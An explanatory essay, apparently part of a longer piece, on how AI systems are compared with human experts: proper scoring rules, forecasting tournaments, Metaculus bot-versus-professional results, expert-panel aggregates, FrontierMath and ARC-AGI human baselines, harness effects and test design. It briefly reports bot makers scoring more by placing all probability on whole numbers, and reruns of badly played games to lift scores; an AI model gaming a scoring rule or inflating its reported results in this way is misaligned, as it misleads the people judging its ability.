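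The machines' 16.1% is better compared with the score a second professional would get. Even if just as good as the first, the second professional would sometimes produce worse work on the same project. If evaluators judged a fifth of such pairs to be equal, the second professional would score 60%. If they treated any two acceptable pieces of work as equal, the score would be close to 100%, and only then would 16.1% mean that machines were about a sixth of the way to matching professionals. Commissioning a second professional for a sample of the projects would show which score is more realistic.

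## Why can the best forecaster lose a forecasting tournament?

Entrants in a forecasting tournament estimate the probabilities of future events, such as a company going public by March. A single forecast is hard to judge, because a 70% chance of rain isn't necessarily wrong if the day stays dry. Organisers therefore score each forecast by how much probability it gave to what happened, and add up the scores over many questions.

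### Scores that reward honest forecasts

For a yes-or-no question, the simplest form of the *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. If the true probability is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is

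p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Nobody can reduce p(1 − p), which comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. The rest is zero only when q equals p, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. A rule with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*.

The *logarithmic score*, or log score, is also proper. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and higher scores are better. The table shows both expected scores for an event with a true probability of 70%.

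| Forecast | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 60% | 0.22 | −0.63 |
| 70% | **0.21** | **−0.61** |
| 80% | 0.22 | −0.64 |
| 90% | 0.25 | −0.76 |
| 100% | 0.30 | minus infinity |

Small changes to a rule can remove this property. If organisers used the plain difference between forecast and outcome instead of its square, an honest forecast of 70% would have an expected score of 0.42, and a forecast of 100% would have a lower, and therefore better, expected score of 0.30.

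Two proper scoring rules can produce different winners from the same forecasts. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) gives the example of an imaginary football match in which Brazil beats Ghana. One forecaster gave a Brazilian win 55%, a draw 45% and a defeat 0%, while another gave them 50%, 30% and 20%. The log score favours the first forecaster, because it counts only the probability given to what happened. The Brier score narrowly favours the second, because its three-outcome version also penalises putting so much of the remaining probability on a draw.

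### What a prize for first place changes

Proper scoring rules encourage honest forecasts from people who want the best expected score, but a prize for first place encourages entrants to maximize their chance of winning instead. If an event has a 70% chance of happening and 299 entrants all say 70%, a 300th who says the same ties with them. Saying 100% would worsen that entrant's expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.30 but give them a 70% chance of finishing first alone.

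An entrant who forecast 71% would win just as often, since any forecast above 70% scores better than everyone else's when the event happens. Even an entrant who forecast 69% would win 30% of the time, which is much better than a one-in-300 share of a tie. Adding 99 more questions wouldn't remove the incentive to gamble, because the entrant could copy everyone else's forecasts on those and gamble on one.

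How far a forecaster should exaggerate to win depends on what rivals are likely to report. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters, the first of whom believes an event has an 80% chance and the second 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, and so expects to win 20% of the time. By reporting more than 90%, the first can expect to win 80% of the time.

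Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled two forecasters who care partly about their score and partly about beating each other. In this model, a competitive forecaster should typically push probabilities towards 0 or 100%. Lichtendahl and Winkler also worked out what happens when both forecasters are competitive, and how someone who receives the exaggerated forecasts can correct for them. The correction is hard to use because an organiser rarely knows how much each entrant cares about winning.

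Exaggerated forecasts may not always harm the people who use them. Witkowski and colleagues cite a later model in which the simple average of exaggerated forecasts was more accurate than the simple average of honest ones. They reply that better ways of combining forecasts exist and can use honest reports. Still, a contest that picks a single winner can rank a person or program that gambles well above a better forecaster.

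Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict college basketball results. He said that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the submission with the best chance of winning a prize.

In 2010, MacKay was leading his mathematics department's World Cup forecasting tournament with a few matches left, so he switched to more cautious probabilities to protect his lead. He noticed that they almost exactly matched the bookmakers' odds, which his head of department, in second place, had been copying throughout. After the department changed to log scores, some players gambled everything near the end and finished with scores of minus infinity. MacKay advises collecting all the forecasts in advance and avoiding winner-takes-all prizes.

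### Luck in a large field

Honest forecasters can also lose through bad luck. MacKay compares a perfect forecaster with one who is always off by 10 percentage points, on events with a true probability of 50%. The error worsens the second forecaster's Brier score by an average of 0.01 per question, while luck typically moves it by 0.1 on a single question. The worse forecaster therefore still has a 16% chance of being ahead after 100 questions, and a 2% chance after 400.

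An upset that is unlikely in a two-person contest becomes very likely in a large one. If 20 forecasters each said 40% or 60% at random on those 100 questions, at least one would beat the perfect forecaster about 95% of the time.

In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated tournaments with 300 contestants and 100 questions, whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. The contestants' typical errors were spread evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. In one-against-one comparisons, a forecaster with a typical error of 10 points beat one with a typical error of 20 points 92% of the time. But the tournament winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate contestants never won.

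The best forecasters lost because they all gave nearly the true probabilities. Their scores were therefore nearly the same, and together they had little more chance of winning than one of them would have had alone. Less accurate contestants gave more varied forecasts, and some happened to err towards what occurred. Aldous contrasts this with sport, where mistakes rarely help. A forecaster who says 60% when the true probability is 50% gains from the error almost as often as they lose.

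The effect was weaker when nobody in the simulation was very accurate. With errors ranging from 15 to 45 points, better forecasters were more likely to win, though the winner was still often outside the best few. Aldous acknowledges that his model treats contestants' errors as independent. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so a weaker forecaster has less chance of winning by luck.

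There is good evidence that tournaments can identify skill. The Good Judgment Project, a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, named its top 2% of forecasters "superforecasters", and research quoted by Aldous found that they stayed accurate over hundreds of later questions. But the project selected a group, which is easier than finding the single best person. The size of a winner's lead also matters. MacKay suggests that if two people's forecasts typically differ by 10 points, a gap of more than 0.02 in their average Brier scores over 100 questions is unlikely to be luck. He won the 2010 tournament by 0.002 over 64 matches and concludes he was probably lucky.

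### Giving the prize by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues proved that a rule for awarding a single prize can't reliably avoid encouraging exaggeration if it picks the winner from the forecasts and outcomes without using chance. Such a rule has only finitely many possible results, while a forecaster can choose from infinitely many probabilities, so an honest forecast can't always be strictly better than every alternative.

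Their solution is a lottery in which better scores bring better odds. It adapts an idea from Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, who based each forecaster's payment on the difference between that forecaster's score and the average of the others'. With n entrants, each wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others),

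where the score is 1 minus the Brier score, so that higher is better.

Suppose two entrants forecast an event that has a 70% chance of happening. If both say 70%, each has a 50% chance of winning the prize. If one says 100% instead, that entrant's chance of winning becomes 54.5% if the event happens and 24.5% if it doesn't. That averages 45.5%, so exaggerating now lowers the entrant's chance of winning.

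But the lottery often picks someone other than the best forecaster. With n entrants, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster in a field of 300 would have at most a 1 in 150 chance. Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose a second version, which holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of winning approaches certainty as the number of questions grows. This version encourages honesty only if entrants believe the questions are unrelated, and several questions about the same election would be related.

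Separate lotteries also need far more questions than ordinary Brier scoring. After 100 questions, ordinary scoring has an 84% chance of ranking MacKay's perfect forecaster above the one who is 10 points off, compared with about 54% for the lotteries. Reaching 98% takes 400 questions with ordinary scoring and about 40,000 with the lotteries.

Organisers could avoid much of this loss by using the lottery only to award the money and judging accuracy from the full scores. But entrants who want to top a published ranking would still have a reason to exaggerate their forecasts. The lottery is also unsuitable for log scores, which have no lower limit. Witkowski and colleagues proved, under mild conditions, that no method of this kind can both guarantee honesty and consistently favour the forecaster with the better expected log score.

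### Scores that depend on the other entrants

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, bases its scores on the log score. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that log scores on yes-or-no questions are never positive, which users found unintuitive. One alternative is the *peer score*, which compares an entrant's log score with the average of everyone else's:

100 × (ln q − average of ln q for the other entrants),

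where q is the probability that each entrant gave to what happened. The peer scores on a question always add up to zero. Subtracting the others' average doesn't change which forecast has the best expected score, so the rule is still proper for entrants who want as many points as possible.

The number of points available depends on the field. In the table below, three people forecast an event that then happens, and only the third person's forecast changes.

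| Entrant | Peer score if the third says 40% | Peer score if the third says 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Says 80% | +49 | +153 |
| Says 60% | +6 | +110 |
| Third entrant | −55 | −263 |

The gap between the people who said 80% and 60% is 43 points whether or not they face a weak opponent. But someone who skips the question gets no points, so the person who said 60% gains 6 points on them without a weak opponent and 110 with one, for the same forecast. Missing a question therefore puts a forecaster further behind when opponents are weak.

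Metaculus ranks entrants by the sum of their scores, so an entrant with a higher average can lose to one who answered more questions. An entrant who averages 18 points on 50 questions has 900 points, and finishes behind one who averages 10 points on 100 questions and has 1,000. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, an analysis of a 2026 tournament for bots (forecasting programs), two bots had averages that would have put them in the top five. They finished 21st and 41st because they had answered only 137 and 51 of the 297 questions. Metaculus defends ranking by the sum because a high average on a few questions may be luck.

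The choice between total and average score can change a verdict about people and machines. Metaculus also ranked bots alongside ten professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros, on 99 questions from the same tournament. By total score, nine of the ten Pros finished ahead of every bot. One bot, Preseen-Chestnut, missed 28 questions and came 15th by total score, but only four Pros had a higher average than its 23.2 points. The bot's average is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 11 to 35, so it doesn't show that the bot was better than the other six Pros.

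Participation also affects how impressive a rank sounds. The Metaculus Cup is open to people and bots, and many people answer only a few questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the results of bots that Metaculus ran in three Cups.

| Cup | Place among everyone | Place among those who answered over 75% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
| Fall 2025 | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
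| Spring 2026 | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |

In the spring 2026 Cup, a simple bot that Metaculus ran for comparison placed in the top 3% of all entrants but in the bottom half of those who answered most of the questions. It finished ten places lower than the comparison bot in the previous Cup, but ranked in the top 3% rather than the top 5% because the field had doubled. Stronger bots did better than these two.

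### Two results from summer 2026

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Summer Metaculus Cup, which no AI had won before, the Hindustan Times reported. A few weeks earlier, on 20 August, the bot laertes led with 661 points, followed by two people with 621 and 588 (De Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 90% chance gains about 40 points on one who gave it 60%, so a single question could have closed the gap between first and second.

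Metaculus ran a separate comparison between professionals and bots on questions from May to August. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals outscored a team of ten bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.935).

The teams' scores don't depend on how a large field performs. For each question, Metaculus calculates a head-to-head score of

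100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability),

using the probabilities that the teams gave to what happened. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. Metaculus chooses the Pros for their past accuracy and the clarity of their explanations. In the spring edition, it chose the ten bots with the highest total scores on questions that the Pros did not answer. This matters because choosing bots for their success on the shared questions would have favoured those that had been lucky on them.

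The table shows the bot team's average score in each season. A negative score means the Pros were ahead. The summer interval is estimated from the p-value.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
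| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

According to Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans?*, if events have a true probability of 50%, a forecaster who randomly says 28% or 72% will score about 11.3 points worse than a perfect forecaster. By the same calculation, a gap of 20 points corresponds to randomly saying about 21% or 79%, and a gap of 0.26 points to about 46% or 54%.

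The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 was about four standard errors, so luck is a poor explanation. The further change by summer was far too small to be statistically significant. The summer result also doesn't prove that the teams were equal, since either side could have been several points better.

The bots did well partly because only the best of them were chosen for the team. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the same Pros, slightly worse than the bot team's score in the first season. The comparison therefore measures the strongest available bots rather than typical ones.

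The spring result also depended on how Metaculus combined scores across questions. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, a split that would occur less than 1% of the time if each team had an even chance on every question. Counting questions won would have given the humans a clear victory. Their average lead was small because many of the bots' wins were larger. For example, if the Pros say 90% and the bots say 85%, the Pros gain about 6 points when the event happens but lose about 41 when it doesn't. The average is the better measure here because a forecaster who is slightly too confident can win most questions and still give worse probabilities.

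The Pros and the bots also forecast under different conditions. In spring the Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it. The bots answered in the final 90 minutes without seeing the Pros' forecasts, so they had less time but potentially more recent news. Some bot makers had found that they could score more on certain numerical questions by putting all their probability on whole numbers, which was impractical for people entering forecasts by hand. Metaculus changed the format of those questions to remove the advantage.

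The Cup and the team comparison can both be right because they measure different things. The Cup ranks individual entrants, so who finishes at the top depends on who enters, how many questions they answer and which of the strongest entrants is lucky. The team comparison measures the average difference between two selected groups. If ten bots and ten people in the Cup had been equally good and far ahead of everyone else, bots would have taken the top two places 24% of the time. Bots finishing first and second is therefore compatible with a near tie between the best bots and the best people. De Neufville's August standings, in which AI held five of the top ten places, suggest that an even split is realistic.

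The individual rankings of the Pros and bots are also compatible with this. In summer, four Pros finished ahead of every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. If those four Pros had competed in the Cup, a human might have won it, even if the bots had forecast just as well.

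## Should a machine be compared with the average expert, the best expert or the panel combined?

Metaculus took the median of its ten professional forecasters' predictions on each question. Other organisers average their experts' scores, report only the best expert, or credit the group with every question that anyone solved. The choice of method can determine whether the same machine is rated above or below "human level".

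An *expert panel* is the group of qualified people whose results are compared with the machine's. In this invented example, five experts answer the same ten questions, and a tick marks a correct answer.

| Expert | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | 8 |
| B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | | | | | 5 |
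| C | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ | | | | 5 |
| D | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | | | | | 5 |
| E | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ | | | | ✓ | | 4 |

This panel has four plausible scores:

- The average member scores 54%, since the experts gave 27 correct answers out of 50.
- The best member, A, scores 80%.
- The majority answer scores 60%, because at least three experts were right on questions 1 to 6.
- The *union score*, the share of questions that at least one member solved, is 90%.

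A machine that scored 70% would beat the average member and the majority, but lose to the best member and the union. The average score is what a client could expect from a panel member picked at random. The best member's score is relevant to a client who can identify that expert in advance, the majority's to one who can poll all five, and the union's to one who can recognise a correct answer whenever any member gives it.

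### Why a group answer beats most of its members

The majority did better than four of the five experts, because they made different mistakes and outvoted each other's errors. If each expert is right with probability p, independently of the others, a majority of five is right with probability

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)².

If five experts are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time, and if each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right just 32% of the time, so voting lowers accuracy on hard questions. Voting does better when there are many possible wrong answers, because the wrong votes can split. On question 7, two experts were right, and if the other three gave three different wrong answers, the correct answer would still have the most votes.

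For numerical questions, the equivalent of a majority vote is the median. Suppose the true value is 100 and five experts estimate 70, 85, 96, 112 and 140. The median, 96, is off by 4, and the other four estimates are off by 12 to 40. The median can be far too high only if at least three of the five estimates are. If the experts' errors are independent, equally large on average and follow a normal curve, the median's typical error is about 54% of a single expert's. The median usually comes from a different expert on each question, so the panel can be this accurate even if no single member is.

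Combining the experts' answers does not cancel the errors they share. If half the variance in each expert's errors comes from a cause that affects them all, such as an outdated textbook, the typical error of the panel's median is still 80% of a single expert's.

### Picking the best expert afterwards

Expert A's 80% may be partly luck, like the top human score in the AtCoder final. If all five experts had a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, the top score among them would average 7.7 out of 10, and an equally good machine would score below the top expert about 75% of the time.

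Organisers can avoid this by choosing the best expert on one set of questions and using another set for the comparison. Metaculus did something similar when it chose its team of bots by their results on questions the professionals had not answered. In the example, A also did best on the odd-numbered questions and then got four of the five even-numbered ones right. That supports the 80% figure, although five questions is a very small sample.

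### Why the union grows with the panel

Adding a member can raise a panel's union score but never lower it. If each of n members has an independent chance p of solving each problem, the expected union score is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each panel member independently has a 20% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of them solves it is 67% with five members, 83% with eight and 99% with twenty. The average member's score stays at 20%. A machine could therefore beat the combined panel one year and lose to it the next only because the organisers had invited more people.

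Real panels gain less than this because their members tend to find the same problems easy. If every member solves only the same 20% of the problems, the panel's combined score is also 20%, however large the panel is.

### FrontierMath's eight teams

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. The group's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a contest it held at MIT in 2025 for about forty subject experts and exceptional undergraduates. Eight teams of four or five had 4.5 hours for 23 problems. They could write code and use the internet, but not generative AI. OpenAI's o4-mini, then among the best models on FrontierMath, solved five of the same problems, or 22%.

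| Human score | Result | The model's position |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | Ahead by less than one problem |
| Top of the teams' usual range | 26% | Behind by one problem |
| Union of all eight teams | About 35% | Behind by three problems |

The model therefore scored above or below "humans" depending on which row of the table is used for comparison. All three gaps are small for a contest of this length. The 95% Wilson interval for the model's success rate on similar problems runs from about 10% to 42%, which includes every human score in the table.

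If each team had had an independent 19% chance of solving each problem, together they would have solved about 81% of the problems. They actually solved 35%, so they mostly solved the same ones. The model solved no problem that all the teams had missed.

Epoch AI settled on 20% to 30% as its measure of human ability on this set of problems. It considered the teams' average score of 19% too low and their combined score of 35% too high. No team had experts in all four of the advanced subjects, so the average understates what a fully qualified team could do. The combined score counts a problem as solved if any team solved it, which gave the humans something like *pass@8*, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts, while the model had one attempt.

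The forty people could still have scored higher than the union if they had worked together. They were competing for prizes, so all eight teams may have spent time on the same problems. A single cooperating group could have divided the problems among specialists and spent longer on each. But it might have had to choose between conflicting answers, a difficulty the union score doesn't reflect.

Epoch AI also helped the humans by choosing problems that suited their backgrounds, because it wanted to compare reasoning rather than breadth of knowledge. The time limit, however, probably hurt them. The model took 5 to 20 minutes per problem, while participants who answered a survey had spent an average of about 40 minutes on their favourite one. The contest awarded two points for an advanced problem, one for a general problem, and a bonus point for each subject with a correct answer, so teams that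 wanted to win the prizes were maximising points rather than the percentage that Epoch AI later compared with the model's.

Research-level problems made up 70% of the contest but only 40% of the full benchmark. When Epoch AI adjusted for this, the average team's score rose to about 30% and the union's to 52%, so it estimated a human baseline of 30% to 50%. Epoch AI doubted the method because the same adjustment would give the model about 37%, almost twice the 19% it actually scored on the full benchmark. Comparing the model's actual 19% with the humans' adjusted 30% would put the model well behind the average team. Adjusting both scores again puts it ahead of the average team and behind the union.

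The choice of human score no longer affects the verdict on FrontierMath. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest tier, which was not part of the 2025 contest.

### A human score of 100% by construction

The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI tests are puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few examples of a pattern on a coloured grid, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it.

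On the original version of the ARC test, the choice of human score hardly mattered, because the average, the best and the combined score were within three points of each other. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people attempted the private test, scored 97% and 98%, and together solved every task.

Between two and ten people tried each candidate task for ARC-AGI-2, and the foundation kept only the tasks that at least two of them had solved. That rule guaranteed the human panel a score of 100%, even if most people failed most tasks. The critique *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* calls the figure misleading and argues that the foundation's own technical paper implies a human score of about 53%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8% in November 2026, just below the panel's score but far above that estimate for the average person.

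A rule that counts a task as solvable by humans if at least two testers solve it can pass tasks that most people can't do. Suppose that ten people try each task and everyone has a 20% chance of solving it. At least two of them will solve it 62% of the time, so most of these tasks would be accepted. The testers' recorded success rate on the accepted tasks would be 28%, because the rule selects tasks on which they got lucky. A new group of ten would still average 20% on those tasks, and fewer than two of them would solve the task in 38% of cases.

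Selecting tasks by who can solve them also affects the comparison with machines. Suppose humans can solve 60 of 100 candidate tasks and a machine can also solve 60, with 40 in common. If the organisers keep only the tasks that humans can solve, the humans score 100% and the machine 67%. Keeping only the tasks the machine can solve reverses the scores. Selecting human-solvable tasks is reasonable for the foundation's purpose of finding things that people can do and machines can't, but it makes the test poor evidence about which side can do more.

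### ARC-AGI-3 and its reference player

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with 135 small video games, called environments. Players receive no instructions and must discover the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that about ten members of the public tried each game, and that the designers kept a game only if at least two people completed every level at the first attempt.

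The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games again describes the combined panel. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists how many people tried each of the 25 public games and how many completed it. In total, 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, were complete solutions. Completion rates ranged from 100% on one game to two out of 14 people on the hardest. The private games, which decide the official scores, are harder for both people and machines.

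That 42% isn't directly comparable with a machine's score, because it gives no credit for reaching the last level and failing there. ARC-AGI-3 scores machines by how few actions they need, relative to people. The method in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* works as follows:

1. Count the machine's actions on each level. Moves in the game count, but reasoning between moves doesn't.
2. Rank the people who completed that level by their number of actions and take the middle one as the human baseline. With an even number of people, take the slower of the middle two.
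3. Divide the human baseline by the machine's actions and square the result, up to a maximum of 1.15. A level that the machine doesn't complete scores zero.
4. Average the levels, giving level 1 a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. The game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.
5. Average all the games.

An invented game with five levels shows how severe this is.

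| Level and weight | Human baseline, in actions | Machine's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 115% (the maximum) |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% |
| 5 | 40 | Not completed | 0% |

The machine's score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 1.15 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25)/15 = 34%, although it completed four of the five levels. Without the squaring it would have scored 45%. The foundation squares the ratio to penalise machines that try moves at random until something works. To save money, it also stops a machine that has used five times the human number of actions, so any completed level earns at least 4%.

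At launch, the foundation contrasted humans who could solve 100% of the games with frontier models that scored below 1%. The Decoder pointed out that the two figures used different scales. The human figure was the share of games that at least two people had completed, while the machine figure was squared efficiency. Most human attempts at the public games ended before the last level, so they would have scored below 100% under the machines' rules. The gap was still real, since the best model scored only 0.5%, but it was smaller than the two figures suggest.

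The choice of reference player also matters. Suppose five of ten people complete a level, in 12, 20, 30, 40 and 60 actions, and a machine takes 40. At launch, ARC Prize used the second-best human as the baseline, here the player who took 20 actions, so the machine would score 25%. It soon switched to the middle player, who took 30, which would raise the machine's score to 56%. ARC Prize explained that a lucky early choice could give one player an unbeatably low count on some levels. In practice, the change raised overall scores by only about half a percentage point.

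Even the new baseline doesn't represent the typical person, because it leaves out everyone who failed. If the five people who never finished the level in the example were counted as the slowest, the median would fall between someone who needed 60 actions and someone who gave up, and the machine would be better than the typical player. The baseline can also come from a different person on each level, so it describes a player who always finishes and is never unusually slow. It's possible that no one in the panel played that consistently.

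### One model, 100% and 70.3%

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but it scored 70.3% in the foundation's standard setup (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The difference comes from the *harness*, the software that passes each screen to the model and returns its moves to the game. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The 100% score came from a harness called a provider adapter, which also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

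The choice of harness can also change which machine ranks higher. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3% in the standard harness. But GPT-6.2 Astra leads by 100% to 97.7% in the foundation's main results table, which appears to use the adapters.

The foundation used a strict setup because it wanted to know how models cope with a new kind of problem without preparation, like a person visiting the test centre for the first time. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that on a variant of one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% with a harness that researchers at Duke University had built around a few of the public games. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness, so the higher score partly reflected the researchers' ingenuity.

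OpenAI objected that the standard setup was handicapping its models. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the gain from letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning and condense its history. The model had scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action, as The Decoder explained. The ARC Prize Foundation replied that standard settings without company-specific features keep the comparison fair.

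Both sides have a point, because they were defending different comparisons. A common interface makes sense for ranking models. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, since human players could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier. The adapter is also a general feature of OpenAI's service, unlike a harness designed for these games. The foundation now publishes both results, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes them as answers to separate questions.

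Comparing scores across the two harnesses can exaggerate a model's improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 99.9% with the adapter in September 2026, and many reports compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own coverage had made the same comparison. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which was still a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol.

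With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is strong evidence that it was better than the typical player at these games, because the baseline excludes everyone who failed. The figures don't show whether it beat the best player on each level.

### Counting the machine's best attempt

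Machines can also benefit from a union score. A developer can run the same model several times and count a problem as solved if any run succeeds, while each human gets one attempt. The formula is the same as for a panel. The table gives the expected results for a human who solves 60% of problems and a machine that solves 40% per run, assuming independent attempts.

| Attempts | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
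| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 84% | 64% |
| 4 | 97% | 87% |

The human is ahead in every row, but an organiser who gives the human one attempt and the machine two can report that the machine won by 64% to 60%.

Real models gain less from repeated runs than they would if the runs were independent, just as real panels gain less from extra members. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs. Four of the six were the same in both runs, so the combined score was eight problems, or 17%. If each run had had an independent 12.5% chance of solving each problem, the expected combined score would have been 23%.

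Rerunning only the games that went badly also inflates a score. Suppose a machine is equally likely to score 90 or 50 on each game, for an average of 70. If its developers rerun each game below 80 once and keep the higher score, it ends with 50 only when both runs go badly, a quarter of the time. Its average rises to 80 without any improvement in its play, enough to overtake a human who averages 75 with one attempt per game.

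In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the public games, used another model, Fable 5, to rerun any game on which it scored below 80, and kept the higher score. The result shows what two models and their harness could achieve with a second chance, whereas the human baseline comes from people who had one attempt at each game.

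A milder version of the same problem arises when someone runs several settings and quotes the highest score. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the adapter was the highest of six scores, each from a different setting. The others ranged from 96.7% to 98.6%, so the choice made little difference here.

Pooling is fair when both sides pool in the same way. The number of problems solved by at least one of eight FrontierMath teams should be compared with the number solved in at least one of eight runs of the model, and the average team's score with the model's average score per run. Eight runs of one model will probably overlap more in the problems they solve than eight teams of different people, so the pooled human score may grow faster as teams and runs are added. The comparison is still fair to the machine, because a lack of variety is a weakness in a group.

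Giving both sides the same number of attempts isn't enough if nobody can tell which attempt succeeded. Code is easy to check, as in METR's research tasks, but someone who has eight conflicting answers to a mathematics problem and can't check them would have to choose one, perhaps by a vote. In that case both sides should be judged on their majority answer, even though the examiners, who know the solution, could easily give credit if any of the eight were correct.

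The number of attempts can also differ if the organisers match budgets instead. At GPT-6 Astra's best setting, a run over the 55 games in the test cost $18,817, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per attempted game, plus $5 for each one they completed, so the same money would have paid for about 20 people to attempt each game. Even if only one person in seven can finish a game, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of 20 people would complete it. On an equal budget, the machine would be compared with the best of about 20 players on each game, a much harder standard than the median of those who finished.

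## How should a frontier system be tested against a panel of experts?

Organisers can prevent most of these distortions, but only if they make certain decisions before anyone attempts a task. The table lists ten steps in order, with the distortion each one removes.

| Step | Distortion it removes |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down the exact claim | A narrow result that becomes a broad headline |
| 2. Fix the machine's version, tools and budget | One score for several different machines |
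| 3. State how the experts were recruited and paid | A panel that doesn't represent the profession |
| 4. Have each side work separately on the same tasks | Points that depend on who else is playing |
| 5. Grade without knowing whose work it is | Graders' opinions of machines |
| 6. Offer no prize for first place | Gambling, and playing for second |
| 7. Combine human and machine attempts by the same rule | One side's best against the other's average |
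| 8. Publish the decision rule, including what counts as a tie | A verdict chosen after seeing the scores |
| 9. Report several aggregates, and scores at several costs | A winner who depends on one clock or one average |
| 10. Let experts study and attack the system | Weaknesses that ordinary use rarely reveals |

Suppose an insurer wants to know whether an AI system can check drawings of small buildings as well as chartered engineers can. Each task is a set of drawings in which a designer has hidden one serious fault. A reviewer passes by finding the fault without reporting any that aren't there.

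### The claim and the machine

The claim that the system is as good as an engineer is vague, so the insurer could instead test whether, on drawings of houses up to three storeys high, it passes about as often as the average chartered engineer with two hours per set. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an AI-testing network of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to define precisely and in advance what they are measuring, and to say what the test excludes. The insurer's test excludes larger buildings, site visits and disputes with architects, so a good result wouldn't show that the system could replace an engineer.

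The claim also determines who belongs on the panel. To measure how close AI is to general human ability, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing it with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. That panel would be useless to the insurer, because most adults can't read a structural drawing.

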